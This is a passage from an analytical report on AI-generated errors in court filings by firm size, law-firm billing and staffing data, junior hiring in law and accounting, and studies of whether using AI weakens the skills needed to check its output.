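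About 90 percent of the incidents came from firms with 25 lawyers or fewer. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appear more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days. These repeat cases don't explain the high share, because small practices still make up about 91 percent of the private firms when each of the five lawyers is counted only once.

The two largest firms in the count were Morgan & Morgan and K&L Gates. K&L Gates was included because of the State Farm brief, though the lawyer who used AI for that brief worked at Ellis George, a much smaller firm.

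The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible for the errors in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes that don't divide clearly into plaintiff and defendant. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five.

Charlotin's list doesn't record firm size, so updating this count means looking up every firm's size again. Pfefferkorn's sample is about a fifth the size of the October 2026 list of lawyer cases, and it ends before Sullivan & Cromwell's motion.

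### How many lawyers work in small firms?

Half of the incidents is a disproportionate share for lawyers who work alone only if they make up far less than half of all lawyers. The *2025 Annual Report Highlights* from ARDC, the commission that registers and disciplines Illinois lawyers, gives figures for 49,667 lawyers in private practice. The table compares these lawyers with Pfefferkorn's 127 private firms. A ratio of 1 means that a group has as many incidents as its share of lawyers would predict.

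| Firm size | Share of Illinois lawyers | Share of incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 24% | 51% | 2.1 |
| 2–25 | 32% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 26–100 | 13% | 3% | 0.2 |
| More than 100 | 31% | 6% | 0.2 |

Solo practices had about 12 times as many incidents per lawyer as firms with more than 100 lawyers. Those firms had only seven incidents, but even with twice as many, they would account for only about a tenth of the total while employing nearly a third of the lawyers.

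Illinois may be a poor guide to the country, because Chicago has many large firms. If half of all American private-practice lawyers worked alone and 15 percent worked in firms of more than 100, solo lawyers would have incidents roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the twelvefold gap would shrink to about threefold. It is therefore fairly safe to say that large firms have disproportionately few cases, but whether solo lawyers have disproportionately many depends on what share of lawyers work alone.

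Counting incidents per firm also changes the comparison. At a twelfth of the solo rate per lawyer, a firm of 500 lawyers would still have about 42 times as many incidents as one solo practice, so the table offers little reassurance to managing partners at large firms.

Solo lawyers are also overrepresented in professional discipline generally. Illinois Lawyer Now (2025) reports that 60 percent of the lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in 2024 were solo practitioners. They made up 25 percent of lawyers in private practice that year, according to ARDC's *2024 Annual Report Highlights*, for a ratio of 2.4. In 2020, before lawyers had ChatGPT, 46 percent of disciplined lawyers were solo practitioners, according to Illinois Courts. Sherman (2024) gives a base rate of 27.4 percent, for a ratio of 1.7. These comparisons are rough, since some of the disciplined lawyers practised mainly outside Illinois.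 But the ratio of 2.1 for AI errors falls between the two, so much of the overrepresentation of solo lawyers in AI cases may have little to do with AI.

### Does the pattern clear the pyramid?

Solo practices, which have no juniors to supervise, account for half of the incidents. This counts against the idea that unchecked court filings come mainly from partners with too many juniors to supervise. It is weaker evidence that having more juniors per partner reduces errors, because small practices differ from large ones in many other ways.

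One difference between large-firm and solo lawyers is how much they file. Many lawyers at large firms work on mergers or tax and never go to court, and those who do often work on a brief together. Suppose a large-firm lawyer is half as likely as a solo lawyer to do court work, and each large-firm brief takes the time of four lawyers instead of one. The large firm then produces an eighth as many briefs per lawyer, and the twelvefold gap in incidents per lawyer shrinks to a 1.5-fold gap per brief. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither seems extreme. Counting incidents per brief would be far more informative than counting them per lawyer.

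A solo lawyer also has no colleague to read the draft. If a second reader catches 60 percent of the errors the first missed, a lawyer without one files 2.5 times as many errors, which would be enough to explain the remaining gap. If this is the main reason, the staffing pyramid helps because it provides second readers.

A firm can have other people who could check a draft and still not use them. According to Vaquill's list of sanctions, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments in *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration case decided in June 2026, and the firm's lawyers didn't check the citations. Critics of the pyramid would expect this failure. Pfefferkorn's categories can't show how common it is, because they measure headcount and not leverage. A firm of 20 lawyers could have 20 partners, or two partners and 18 associates.

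Cheaper tools are another possible reason. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers said they had turned to ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who got caught had most often used chatbots. But by October 2026 about 30 to 40 of the 117 American lawyer entries that named a tool involved a product sold to lawyers, so paying for legal software does not guarantee that a filing is free of errors. Hicks describes a free website where anyone can look up a case, so the price of a database is a poor excuse for citing one that doesn't exist. Price matters more for subtler errors. Liu and colleagues found that restricted access to legal records limited even the best AI checkers.

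It is also unclear whether small practices use AI more than larger firms. Clio, which sells software to law firms, found in its *Legal Trends & Benchmarks* survey that 72 percent of solo practitioners used some AI but only 8 percent used it widely.

Small practices have fewer assistants to look things up, and their lawyers are often short of time. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives among the pressures on lawyers who made these mistakes, and Liu and colleagues list three cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. This explanation is plausible, though lawyers facing sanctions have an obvious reason to give it. If it is true, workload is a problem for both a solo lawyer with no help and a partner with nine drafts to release.

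Success-based fees, which are common in injury claims and pay nothing extra for checking, could explain the excess of plaintiffs' lawyers. If both sides were equally prone to errors, a split as uneven as 64 to 35 would be very unlikely by chance. But plaintiffs' firms also tend to be smaller than the firms that defend companies, and Pfefferkorn doesn't break down firm size by side. The mix of disputes only weakly supports the success-fee explanation. Contract cases were the largest group of lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, with 135, compared with 76 injury and similar claims, and businesses in contract disputes often pay by the hour. Comparing solo plaintiffs' lawyers with solo defence lawyers would help to separate the effect of fees from that of firm size.

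### Who gets caught

Large firms may also be better at keeping their errors out of court decisions. They can afford to check every citation before filing. If an error gets through, they can quickly file a correction or settle the case before a judge writes about it, so the error never enters the database.

Differences in how often errors end up in a court decision can't easily explain a twelvefold gap between solo lawyers and large firms by themselves. If half of solo lawyers' errors ended up in a decision, only one in 24 of large firms' errors could. But if differences in filing already reduce the gap to a factor of 1.5, a rate of one in three at large firms would explain the rest.

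Whether an error is found also depends on the opponent. A small plaintiff's firm that sues a company often faces a large defence firm with staff to check the plaintiff's brief, but the small firm has fewer people to check the defence's brief. Small firms' errors would then be more likely to be found, even if both sides made equally many.

Gaps in the database could, however, understate the already large share of cases that come from small practices. According to UNC Law Library's figures, about 720 of the 1,058 American cases in June 2026 came from federal courts, although Hicks notes that people file the vast majority of cases in state courts. State courts handle most divorces and minor crimes, which solo lawyers probably take more often than large firms do.

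### Work that never reaches a court

All of these cases became known because a lawyer gave a document to a judge and an opponent who had reason to look for mistakes. A contract goes to another firm that wants to close the deal, and it usually contains no case citations to check. A letter of advice goes to a client who has no reason to publish it. Consulting reports don't go to a judge, so the Deloitte and KPMG reports could have entered Charlotin's list only if someone had relied on them in a lawsuit.

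These documents make up much of what large firms sell. A law firm with no recorded AI errors in court could still send out unchecked contracts every week. If one of those contracts led to a lawsuit years later, the judge would probably write about what the disputed clause meant, and might never learn that AI had drafted it.

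## Data and surveys on fees, staffing and junior hiring

A firm that bills by the hour loses income when AI cuts ten hours of drafting to half an hour. Many people therefore expected AI to push firms towards fixed fees and fewer juniors under each partner. Either change would affect who checks drafts and who pays for the checking. Neither has gone far at large American law firms, where the data are best. New law graduates and trainee accountants are finding fewer jobs, but AI may not be the main reason.

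### Hourly billing in 2026

American companies pay 90 percent of their legal fees under standard hourly arrangements, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and considers hourly billing out of date, but the figure comes from invoices processed by its software for corporate legal departments. The data therefore leave out most people who hire a lawyer for a divorce or an injury claim.

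The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession interviewed ten large firms, which expected hourly billing to survive. None planned to charge clients separately for its investment in AI, though one interviewee expected to recover the cost through higher rates. Nine thought clients would benefit from better work, not just cheaper work. None felt it could yet estimate jobs well enough to rely on fixed fees.

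Rates have risen quickly since then. The average large firm raised its rates by 7.3 percent in 2025. At the 100 largest firms, known as the Am Law 100, rates rose by 9.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). That increase makes up for losing about 9 percent of the hours. If a job fell from ten hours to 4.5, the rate would have to more than double, from $600 to about $1,330, to bring in the same fee.

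Firms haven't needed such increases, because they are billing more hours. Hours at the average firm rose by 1.9 percent in 2025 and by 2.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth to tariffs, changes in regulation and other political upheaval. Strong demand may therefore be hiding the hours that AI saves. It also makes unpaid checking more expensive, because busy lawyers could spend that time on paid work.

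LexisNexis, which sells research and AI tools to lawyers, surveyed 803 lawyers and support staff in Britain and Ireland in August and September 2024. Its report, *Client experience is now the focus for law firm leaders*, found that 39 percent of lawyers at medium and large firms expected to change their billing because of AI, up from 26 percent that January. Only 17 percent thought AI would end hourly billing. In the January survey, 87 percent of firm leaders said they billed by the hour, and 69 percent said they also charged fixed fees for whole matters. Those shares count every firm that uses a method, however little, so they can't be compared with the American figure, which is a share of the money.

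Leaders and associates also disagreed about how much hours matter inside the firm. When choosing the most important measures of a lawyer's performance, 34 percent of leaders included billable hours, while 55 percent of associates included their annual hours target. Such a target encourages associates to check AI drafts only if the firm counts checking time toward the target.

### What clients pay for

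None of these surveys asked clients whether they pay for the hours lawyers spend checking AI drafts. Many clients couldn't have answered, because most don't know whether or how their outside firms use AI, according to Thomson Reuters. More than 80 percent of senior corporate lawyers don't require those firms to use it.

The closest evidence is the share of their bills that clients pay. The firms in Thomson Reuters' data collected 90.3 percent of the value of their work at the rates agreed with clients. The share would be lower at standard rates, because firms often agree to discounts. Associates had the lowest average of any group, at 85.6 percent. If a firm bills $600 for an hour of checking that costs it $300, it would collect about $514 at that average, so checking by an associate with no other paid work would still be profitable. But the average covers all associate work, and the share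 collected for checking may be lower.

Thomson Reuters sees the write-offs as a buffer. If clients pay for only 8.6 of every ten associate hours, AI can take over the other 1.4 without reducing the firm's income. This helps explain why firms have adopted AI without changing how they charge. Replacing those unpaid hours could also hurt checking, because they may include time associates spent rereading and correcting drafts.

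LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) also describes clients paying more slowly, despite a large rise in revenue. A partner who is chasing unpaid bills may hesitate to add four hours of checking to the next one, even if the clients do eventually pay.

Moving to fixed fees might change less than it seems. Corporate clients told Thomson Reuters they want firms to propose new ways of charging, while firms complained that clients convert every proposal back into hourly rates. A client who uses last year's hours to convert a fixed price into an hourly rate will expect a lower price once AI shortens the work. The firm then keeps less of the saving and has less money to spend on checking.

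### Leverage at a record

Miranda (2026), in Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, defines demand leverage as the billable hours worked by everyone below equity partner, divided by the billable hours worked by equity partners. The time a partner spends reading a draft without charging for it therefore does not affect the ratio.

Miranda gives separate figures for associates and for non-equity partners, who have the title of partner but don't own a share of the firm. Associate leverage reached a record 1.55 in the last quarter of 2025. The chart and the other figures show that this ratio covers associates only, although one sentence in the analysis describes it as covering everyone below equity partner. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Miranda's figures.

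| Period | Associate hours per equity partner hour | Non-equity partner hours per equity partner hour | Both together | Associate hours per hour of any partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | 1.44 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.96 |
| 2020 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| Late 2023 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.78 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.47 | 0.91 | 2.38 | 0.77 |

The rows for 2008 and 2020 are approximate because the two figures in each may come from different quarters. Associate leverage is usually lower in the first half of the year, so it could reach another record in late 2026.

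By the usual measure, equity partners are spread more thinly than ever. But counting non-equity partners too, associates work no more hours per partner hour than in late 2023, and fewer than in 2008. If non-equity partners review most drafts, the record ratio for equity partners is a poor guide to how much senior attention each draft gets. The record is more worrying if equity partners still have to approve everything important. The ratio also doesn't show how many drafts each partner has to release.

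Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) attributes the rise to profit. Associates and non-equity partners bring in far more in fees than they cost, so firms keep the number of equity partners small and give more work to the people below them. Associates and non-equity partners each billed over 4 percent more hours in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while equity partners billed fewer. If associates bill 4 percent more and equity partners 1 percent less, a ratio of 1.40 becomes 1.47.

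Miranda adds that firms kept hiring throughout, unlike in 2008, when the record coincided with layoffs. The analysis leaves open whether AI has contributed, but AI can't be the main cause of the longer trend, because non-equity partner leverage has risen almost every year since 2009. The figures are also inconsistent with the idea that AI has already emptied the lower levels of large law firms.

### New law graduates

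The number of lawyers at the average large firm rose by 2.9 percent in 2025, but fewer of the recruits came straight from law school. NALP, an association of legal careers staff, tracks each graduating class. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that 92.8 percent of graduates whose status was known had a job by March 2026, the second-highest rate on record. They held 32,619 jobs, about 2,700 fewer than the previous class.

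The smaller class explains most of that fall, because NALP counts the jobs that graduates took, not the jobs on offer. The class was 7.0 percent smaller, and if the same share of graduates had found work as in 2024, it would have had about 32,860 jobs, only about 240 more than it did. The federal government also froze hiring in January 2025, and the number of graduates who took federal jobs fell by 37 percent.

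Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before. This was the first fall since the class of 2014. The graduating class shrank by only slightly less, but large firms could have hired as many people from a smaller class, so they probably wanted fewer.

AI is unlikely to have caused large law firms to hire fewer 2025 graduates, because the firms chose most of them in 2023, when few lawyers had much experience with generative AI. Large firms recruit mainly through summer programmes, which they fill about two years before the students graduate. The median number of summer offers per office was seven in 2023, the lowest since 1993, and fell to six in 2024. ABA Journal attributes the decline to an uncertain economy and to firms that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

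Gray leaves open whether the fall is a temporary correction or the start of a structural change driven partly by AI. She notes that graduate jobs in business are at their lowest level in 35 years. The class of 2027 will be a better test of AI's effect, because firms recruited its members in 2025, when AI tools were already common.

Firms also seem to prefer lawyers trained elsewhere. SurePoint, which sells software to law firms, reports in *Law School to Law Firm* (2026) that 51.4 percent of the associates who joined the 200 largest American firms in 2025 came from other employers. In a study by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, most firms planned to favour experienced associates over new graduates through 2027, according to a Reuters account quoted by Above the Law. Becker's theory of training would predict this preference if clients stopped paying for juniors to learn. But experienced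 hires had already outnumbered graduates in several earlier years, so AI did not start the practice.

Total employment figures would not show such a shift. American legal services employed 1.8 percent more people in July 2026 than a year earlier, but as FindLaw points out, that figure doesn't separate lawyers from assistants or juniors from seniors.

### Accounting and consulting firms

Britain's four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, took on 5,400 graduates and apprentices in 2025, down from 6,500 in 2023. Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025) attributes the drop to a decline in advisory work and reports that the cuts had slowed. All four firms also do consulting, so the figures cover trainee consultants as well as trainee auditors.

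PwC's explanations for its reduced junior hiring show how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from those of the economy. Its British firm took on 200 fewer entry-level staff in 2025. *PwC slashes 200 graduate roles amid UK slowdown* quotes the firm's chief executive, Marco Amitrano, as saying both that AI was "reshaping roles" and that the lower numbers reflected a slowdown in investment and deal-making. Fortune (2025) reports that he considered weak productivity the biggest factor. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he expected the hiring of young people across the professional services to "push back up".

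A recovery would suggest that the economy was the larger cause, but so far an executive has only forecast one. Meanwhile, more graduates are competing for the remaining places. PwC's British firm received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places, 35 percent more than the year before. The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026) also reports that the firm has chosen not to automate some junior work so that staff can develop judgment, which suggests that it still expects to need human reviewers.

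PwC's American firm gives AI a larger role. Fortune cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that set out a plan to cut entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firm's chief executive said in August 2026 that it was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. Data scientists may be good at testing AI systems but may not know enough accounting to notice when a draft applies the wrong standard.

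By contrast, Australia's large accounting firms are recruiting graduates in subjects other than accounting and offering them fast-track accountancy training, because a professional body expects a shortage of 6,000 accountants by 2030. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to the cost of degrees. The same AI tools are available in Australia, Britain and the United States, so AI alone cannot explain such differences in hiring.

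### Payroll and job-posting studies

Economists have looked for the effect of AI in much larger samples. According to Ide, five studies from 2024 to 2026 found that junior workers have done worse, relative to others, in occupations more exposed to AI. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the payroll company ADP's monthly records of millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Because the 13 percent is a relative decline, the share of jobs that disappeared may be smaller. For example, a 9 percent fall in the most exposed occupations and 5 percent growth in the least exposed would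 produce the same figure.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations, using online career profiles and job postings that covered about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 8 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. In Britain, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that junior employment fell by about 6 percent at firms highly exposed to AI.

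The timing causes most of the dispute. The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies had just finished a hiring boom. Many jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, are in industries that borrow and expand when interest rates are low. Higher rates could therefore have reduced junior hiring in these jobs even without ChatGPT.

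Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed the effect of interest rates by comparing workers at the same firm in the same month. If higher rates make a company cut all its hiring by a tenth, the comparison removes the effect. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies. But rates could still affect jobs within a firm unequally. If a bank postpones a software project because of higher rates, it needs fewer young programmers but just as many branch staff, and the difference would look like an effect of AI.

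Hosseini and Lichtinger's results on seniority may also have causes other than AI. In a downturn, firms often stop hiring juniors first because it is cheaper than dismissing experienced staff. Companies that advertise for AI specialists may be the ones that expanded fastest in 2021 and so had the most hiring to reverse.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants and lawyers. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent by the end of 2024. This result doesn't directly contradict the American findings, because averages over people who already have jobs could hide a drop in the hiring of newcomers.

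AI has probably reduced some junior hiring in the economy as a whole, though how much is uncertain. The evidence is weaker for large law firms, where junior hiring began to fall before AI could have had much effect on recruiting. The data in these studies also end before the release of the most capable current models, which can do far more of a junior's work than the tools of 2023 and 2024.

### How lawyers say they check

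For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courts, on tasks such as company takeovers, stock-market listings and contract reviews. The lawyers mostly described checks on Chinese companies. The researchers recruited some of them through one researcher's social media and the rest through those participants' colleagues. Thirteen of the 18 had two years' experience or less, so the interviews describe juniors' work much better than partners'.

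These lawyers have to establish facts about companies, which takes more than looking up citations. They compare contracts with official registers, interview shareholders and sometimes visit a factory to confirm that it operates. Twelve of them considered such visits critical for major deals. A visit takes as long as it did before AI. AI systems also can't identify a hidden shareholder from documents that don't mention one.

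One lawyer described checking an AI answer about a regulation by opening each source it cited and comparing the AI's interpretation with the official text. Several participants had found invented references that looked well supported. Participants said such checks could take longer than doing the work by hand, which is close to Yuvaraj's argument that checking uses up the time AI saves.

Yet 11 of the 18 lawyers used AI frequently or very frequently, and 10 said it saved time and effort on routine documents. Perhaps they used it mainly for emails, summaries and first drafts, which are easier to check than a regulation. They may also have checked less thoroughly than they described. The interviews can't confirm either explanation, because nobody observed or timed the lawyers at work.

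Some also used AI at the start of a check. One asked it for a list of risks when investigating a company in an unfamiliar industry, and another used it to find contract risks they might have missed. This can catch omissions, but a junior who starts from an AI's list may not look for risks beyond it. A partner who knows the industry would be more likely to notice a risk missing from the list.

In the September 2024 LexisNexis survey, 54 percent of leaders at medium and large firms used generative AI, compared with 36 percent of associates. When a partner produces the AI draft, a junior may be the only other reader and may be reluctant to question it.

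Statements by firms and lawyers that they check AI drafts are weak evidence that they do. Sullivan & Cromwell would have appeared careful in a survey of firms' policies in early 2026, shortly before it filed its faulty motion.

Law firms could measure checking more directly by adding a separate code for it to their time sheets. They could then compare the entries with invoices to see how long checking takes and how much of it clients pay for, though the entries would leave out any hours that associates don't record.

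## Studies of whether using AI weakens the skill needed to check it

The fear that AI will leave firms without competent checkers combines three claims. Juniors who use AI may never learn the work, experienced people may forget how to do it, and people with less skill may catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Each could be true without the others. For example, a junior might learn less about drafting and still become good at spotting a bad draft. Most studies test only whether people learn or keep a skill, not whether that skill helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

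### Programmers who learned with a chatbot

The clearest evidence that novices learn less with AI comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a software library new to all of them, with or without AI. According to AI Productivity, one group could chat with GPT-4o, while the other had only web search and written documentation. Both groups had 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz.

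Anthropic, which employs the researchers, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

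The largest gap was on debugging, or working out why code fails. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether people who learn with AI are worse at finding errors. The Decoder reports that programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to the Trio library, and that this apparently helped them understand how it works. A junior lawyer who cites a case for the wrong point and has to find a better one may learn the same way.

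Scores also varied with how people used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious or able ones may have asked more conceptual questions. A firm therefore can't count on getting the higher scores by telling all its juniors to ask such questions.

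The participants were new to Trio, but 55 percent of them had at least seven years of coding experience. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, and then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round. They may have been weaker solvers to begin with, although the researchers could measure that from the first round. People also asked for help more often when it cost them less, and a junior with an AI system open all day can ask at almost no cost.

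### Law students who used AI first

Four University of Minnesota law professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, expected to find similar harm among law students. For *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), they randomly assigned about 100 second- and third-year students to two groups and gave everyone the same four tasks. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the study's details.

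| Task | Time limit | Materials | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo explaining a legal rule | 75 minutes | Five legal sources | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | None | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | The student's first memo | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | The student's second memo | Everyone |

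The AI group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the group was told to upload the sources and ask for a summary of the rule. They then had to read the sources themselves, check the summary against them and ask follow-up questions.

In an experiment described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better than those of students without it, and took about 61 minutes instead of 69. The AI group also wrote better second memos after losing access to AI, although the professors had predicted in a preregistered plan that these students would do worse. *Research Insights* doesn't report how much better the second memos were.

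Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the law. His evidence is that the AI users' advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so a better first memo would produce the same pattern even if the students who had it understood no more than the others.

The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding. In the passages Midwest Frontier AI quotes, the only claim about those questions is that early AI use did not reduce comprehension. This is still evidence against the professors' prediction, but a six-question test can easily miss a modest difference.

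Readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports also argued about the time limit. In a reply on its post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), Schwarcz points out that the sources were only 12 pages long and that students without AI used 69 of their 75 minutes on average, which he takes as a sign that they had enough time. But an average so close to the limit could equally mean that many ran out. If so, part of the AI group's lead came from having more time to think. A deadline would have the same effect in a law firm, but the result would then be weaker evidence of how well people learn with AI when they aren't rushed.

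The two trials may differ because the law students had to read the sources and check the AI's work, while the programmers could let the AI write the code and move on. If so, people learn by checking, and a firm that lets its juniors skip it also gives them less training. The law students also had at least a year of legal training. Schwarcz still bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students need the basic skills before they can use it well.

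The last task, in which everyone revised with AI, went less well. Weaker memos tended to improve, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small changes in wording that made their arguments less precise, though he calls this speculation. In one of his earlier experiments, a more advanced model than GPT-4 helped both strong and weak students, so he thinks the decline may be specific to hurried revision. If he is right, good lawyers can miss errors that an AI introduces into their writing, even if their skills haven't weakened.

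Some of this pattern may come from the marking. Suppose graders are slightly inconsistent, so that two sets of marks for the same memos have a correlation of 0.8. A memo that scored 10 points above average the first time would score about 8 points above average the second time, even if nobody changed it, and weak memos would seem to improve. Because no group revised by hand, the trial can't separate this effect from the effect of the AI.

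### Doctors who worked without the AI again

Medicine is an easier field in which to study whether experienced people lose skill, because hospitals record what each doctor finds. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) in the three months afterwards.

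A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

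| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The gain almost disappears once Pedersen and colleagues account for which doctor did each colonoscopy. On average, these doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and trainees might normally improve in that time. The trial had no similar group that never used AI, so it can't rule out that AI held them back.

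The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian margin of error allows for a fall of up to about five percentage points, and the Polish margin allows for a fall as small as two. A true fall of between two and five points would fit both studies, though they counted slightly different growths.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first learned with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who learned without it. The study compared only six doctors, so one unusually talented trainee could account for the difference.

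These doctors still did the whole examination themselves, while AI that drafts a brief takes over much more of the work. A lawyer who stops drafting might therefore lose more skill than a doctor who gets help spotting polyps. Partners may lose less, because most had already handed drafting to associates and they still practise reviewing.

### Work that no longer reaches juniors

The experiments gave every participant a task, but in a firm, a senior with AI may do the task without involving a junior. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes a similar change that happened before generative AI, in hospitals that had adopted surgical robots. In conventional surgery, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's hands, but a robot lets one surgeon do nearly everything, so many trainees mostly watched. A few became skilled anyway, partly by practising on simulators, studying videos and operating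 with little supervision.

Seniors in South Korea's software industry describe a similar change. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) draws on interviews with six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates. Most of the seniors said they now gave AI the coding, debugging and documentation they would once have given to a junior. One, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than Anthropic's Claude, which he could use with a 100,000-won (about $70) subscription. But he had started his own career with this kind of routine debugging and testing, and he worried that nobody knew where the next seniors would come from.

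By contrast, one senior at a large electronics company said that juniors' work and what they learned from it had hardly changed, even though he could now do most of what juniors used to do. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect junior work at large employers, but they call this a tentative hypothesis, and it rests on only one such account. Large law firms probably resemble the electronics company more than the start-up, because they have formal programmes for new associates and their clients still pay for many associate hours.

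The eight younger participants had not yet started their careers, so they mostly described university. One had received the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much less in the one where AI could do the assignments. Another had presented AI-generated material during an internship without checking it, for lack of both understanding and time. The internship account is more useful because it describes an actual unchecked draft, while the first relies on the participant's sense of how much he learned, which people often misjudge.

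*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports interviews with 14 system administrators and other IT staff. They described less experienced colleagues who still did junior tasks but skipped the trial and error that used to teach them. They didn't report that seniors had taken over those tasks. Some had noticed interns who didn't understand basic concepts, and one participant warned that people without the fundamentals can't tell whether an answer is right.

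Participants also described pressure on the time they had for checking. One said some projects that used to take two months now took two weeks. Participants spent many hours testing and correcting AI output, but the people who judged their productivity saw little of this work. Unrecorded hours had tightened auditors' time budgets in the same way.

AI may also reduce contact between juniors and seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior software developers interviewed thought they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, though they still asked about business rules, project conventions and design. That could be a better use of seniors' time, unless seniors also learned from the coding questions what a junior had misunderstood.

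Interviews like these can show how juniors might lose the chance to learn, but not how often it happens. Yu and Moon, for instance, found their participants through personal and professional contacts.

### AI as a teacher

Participants in the same interviews also praised AI as a teacher, and several IT staff compared it to "having a teacher right next to you". A junior lawyer can ask it a basic question at any hour without embarrassment.

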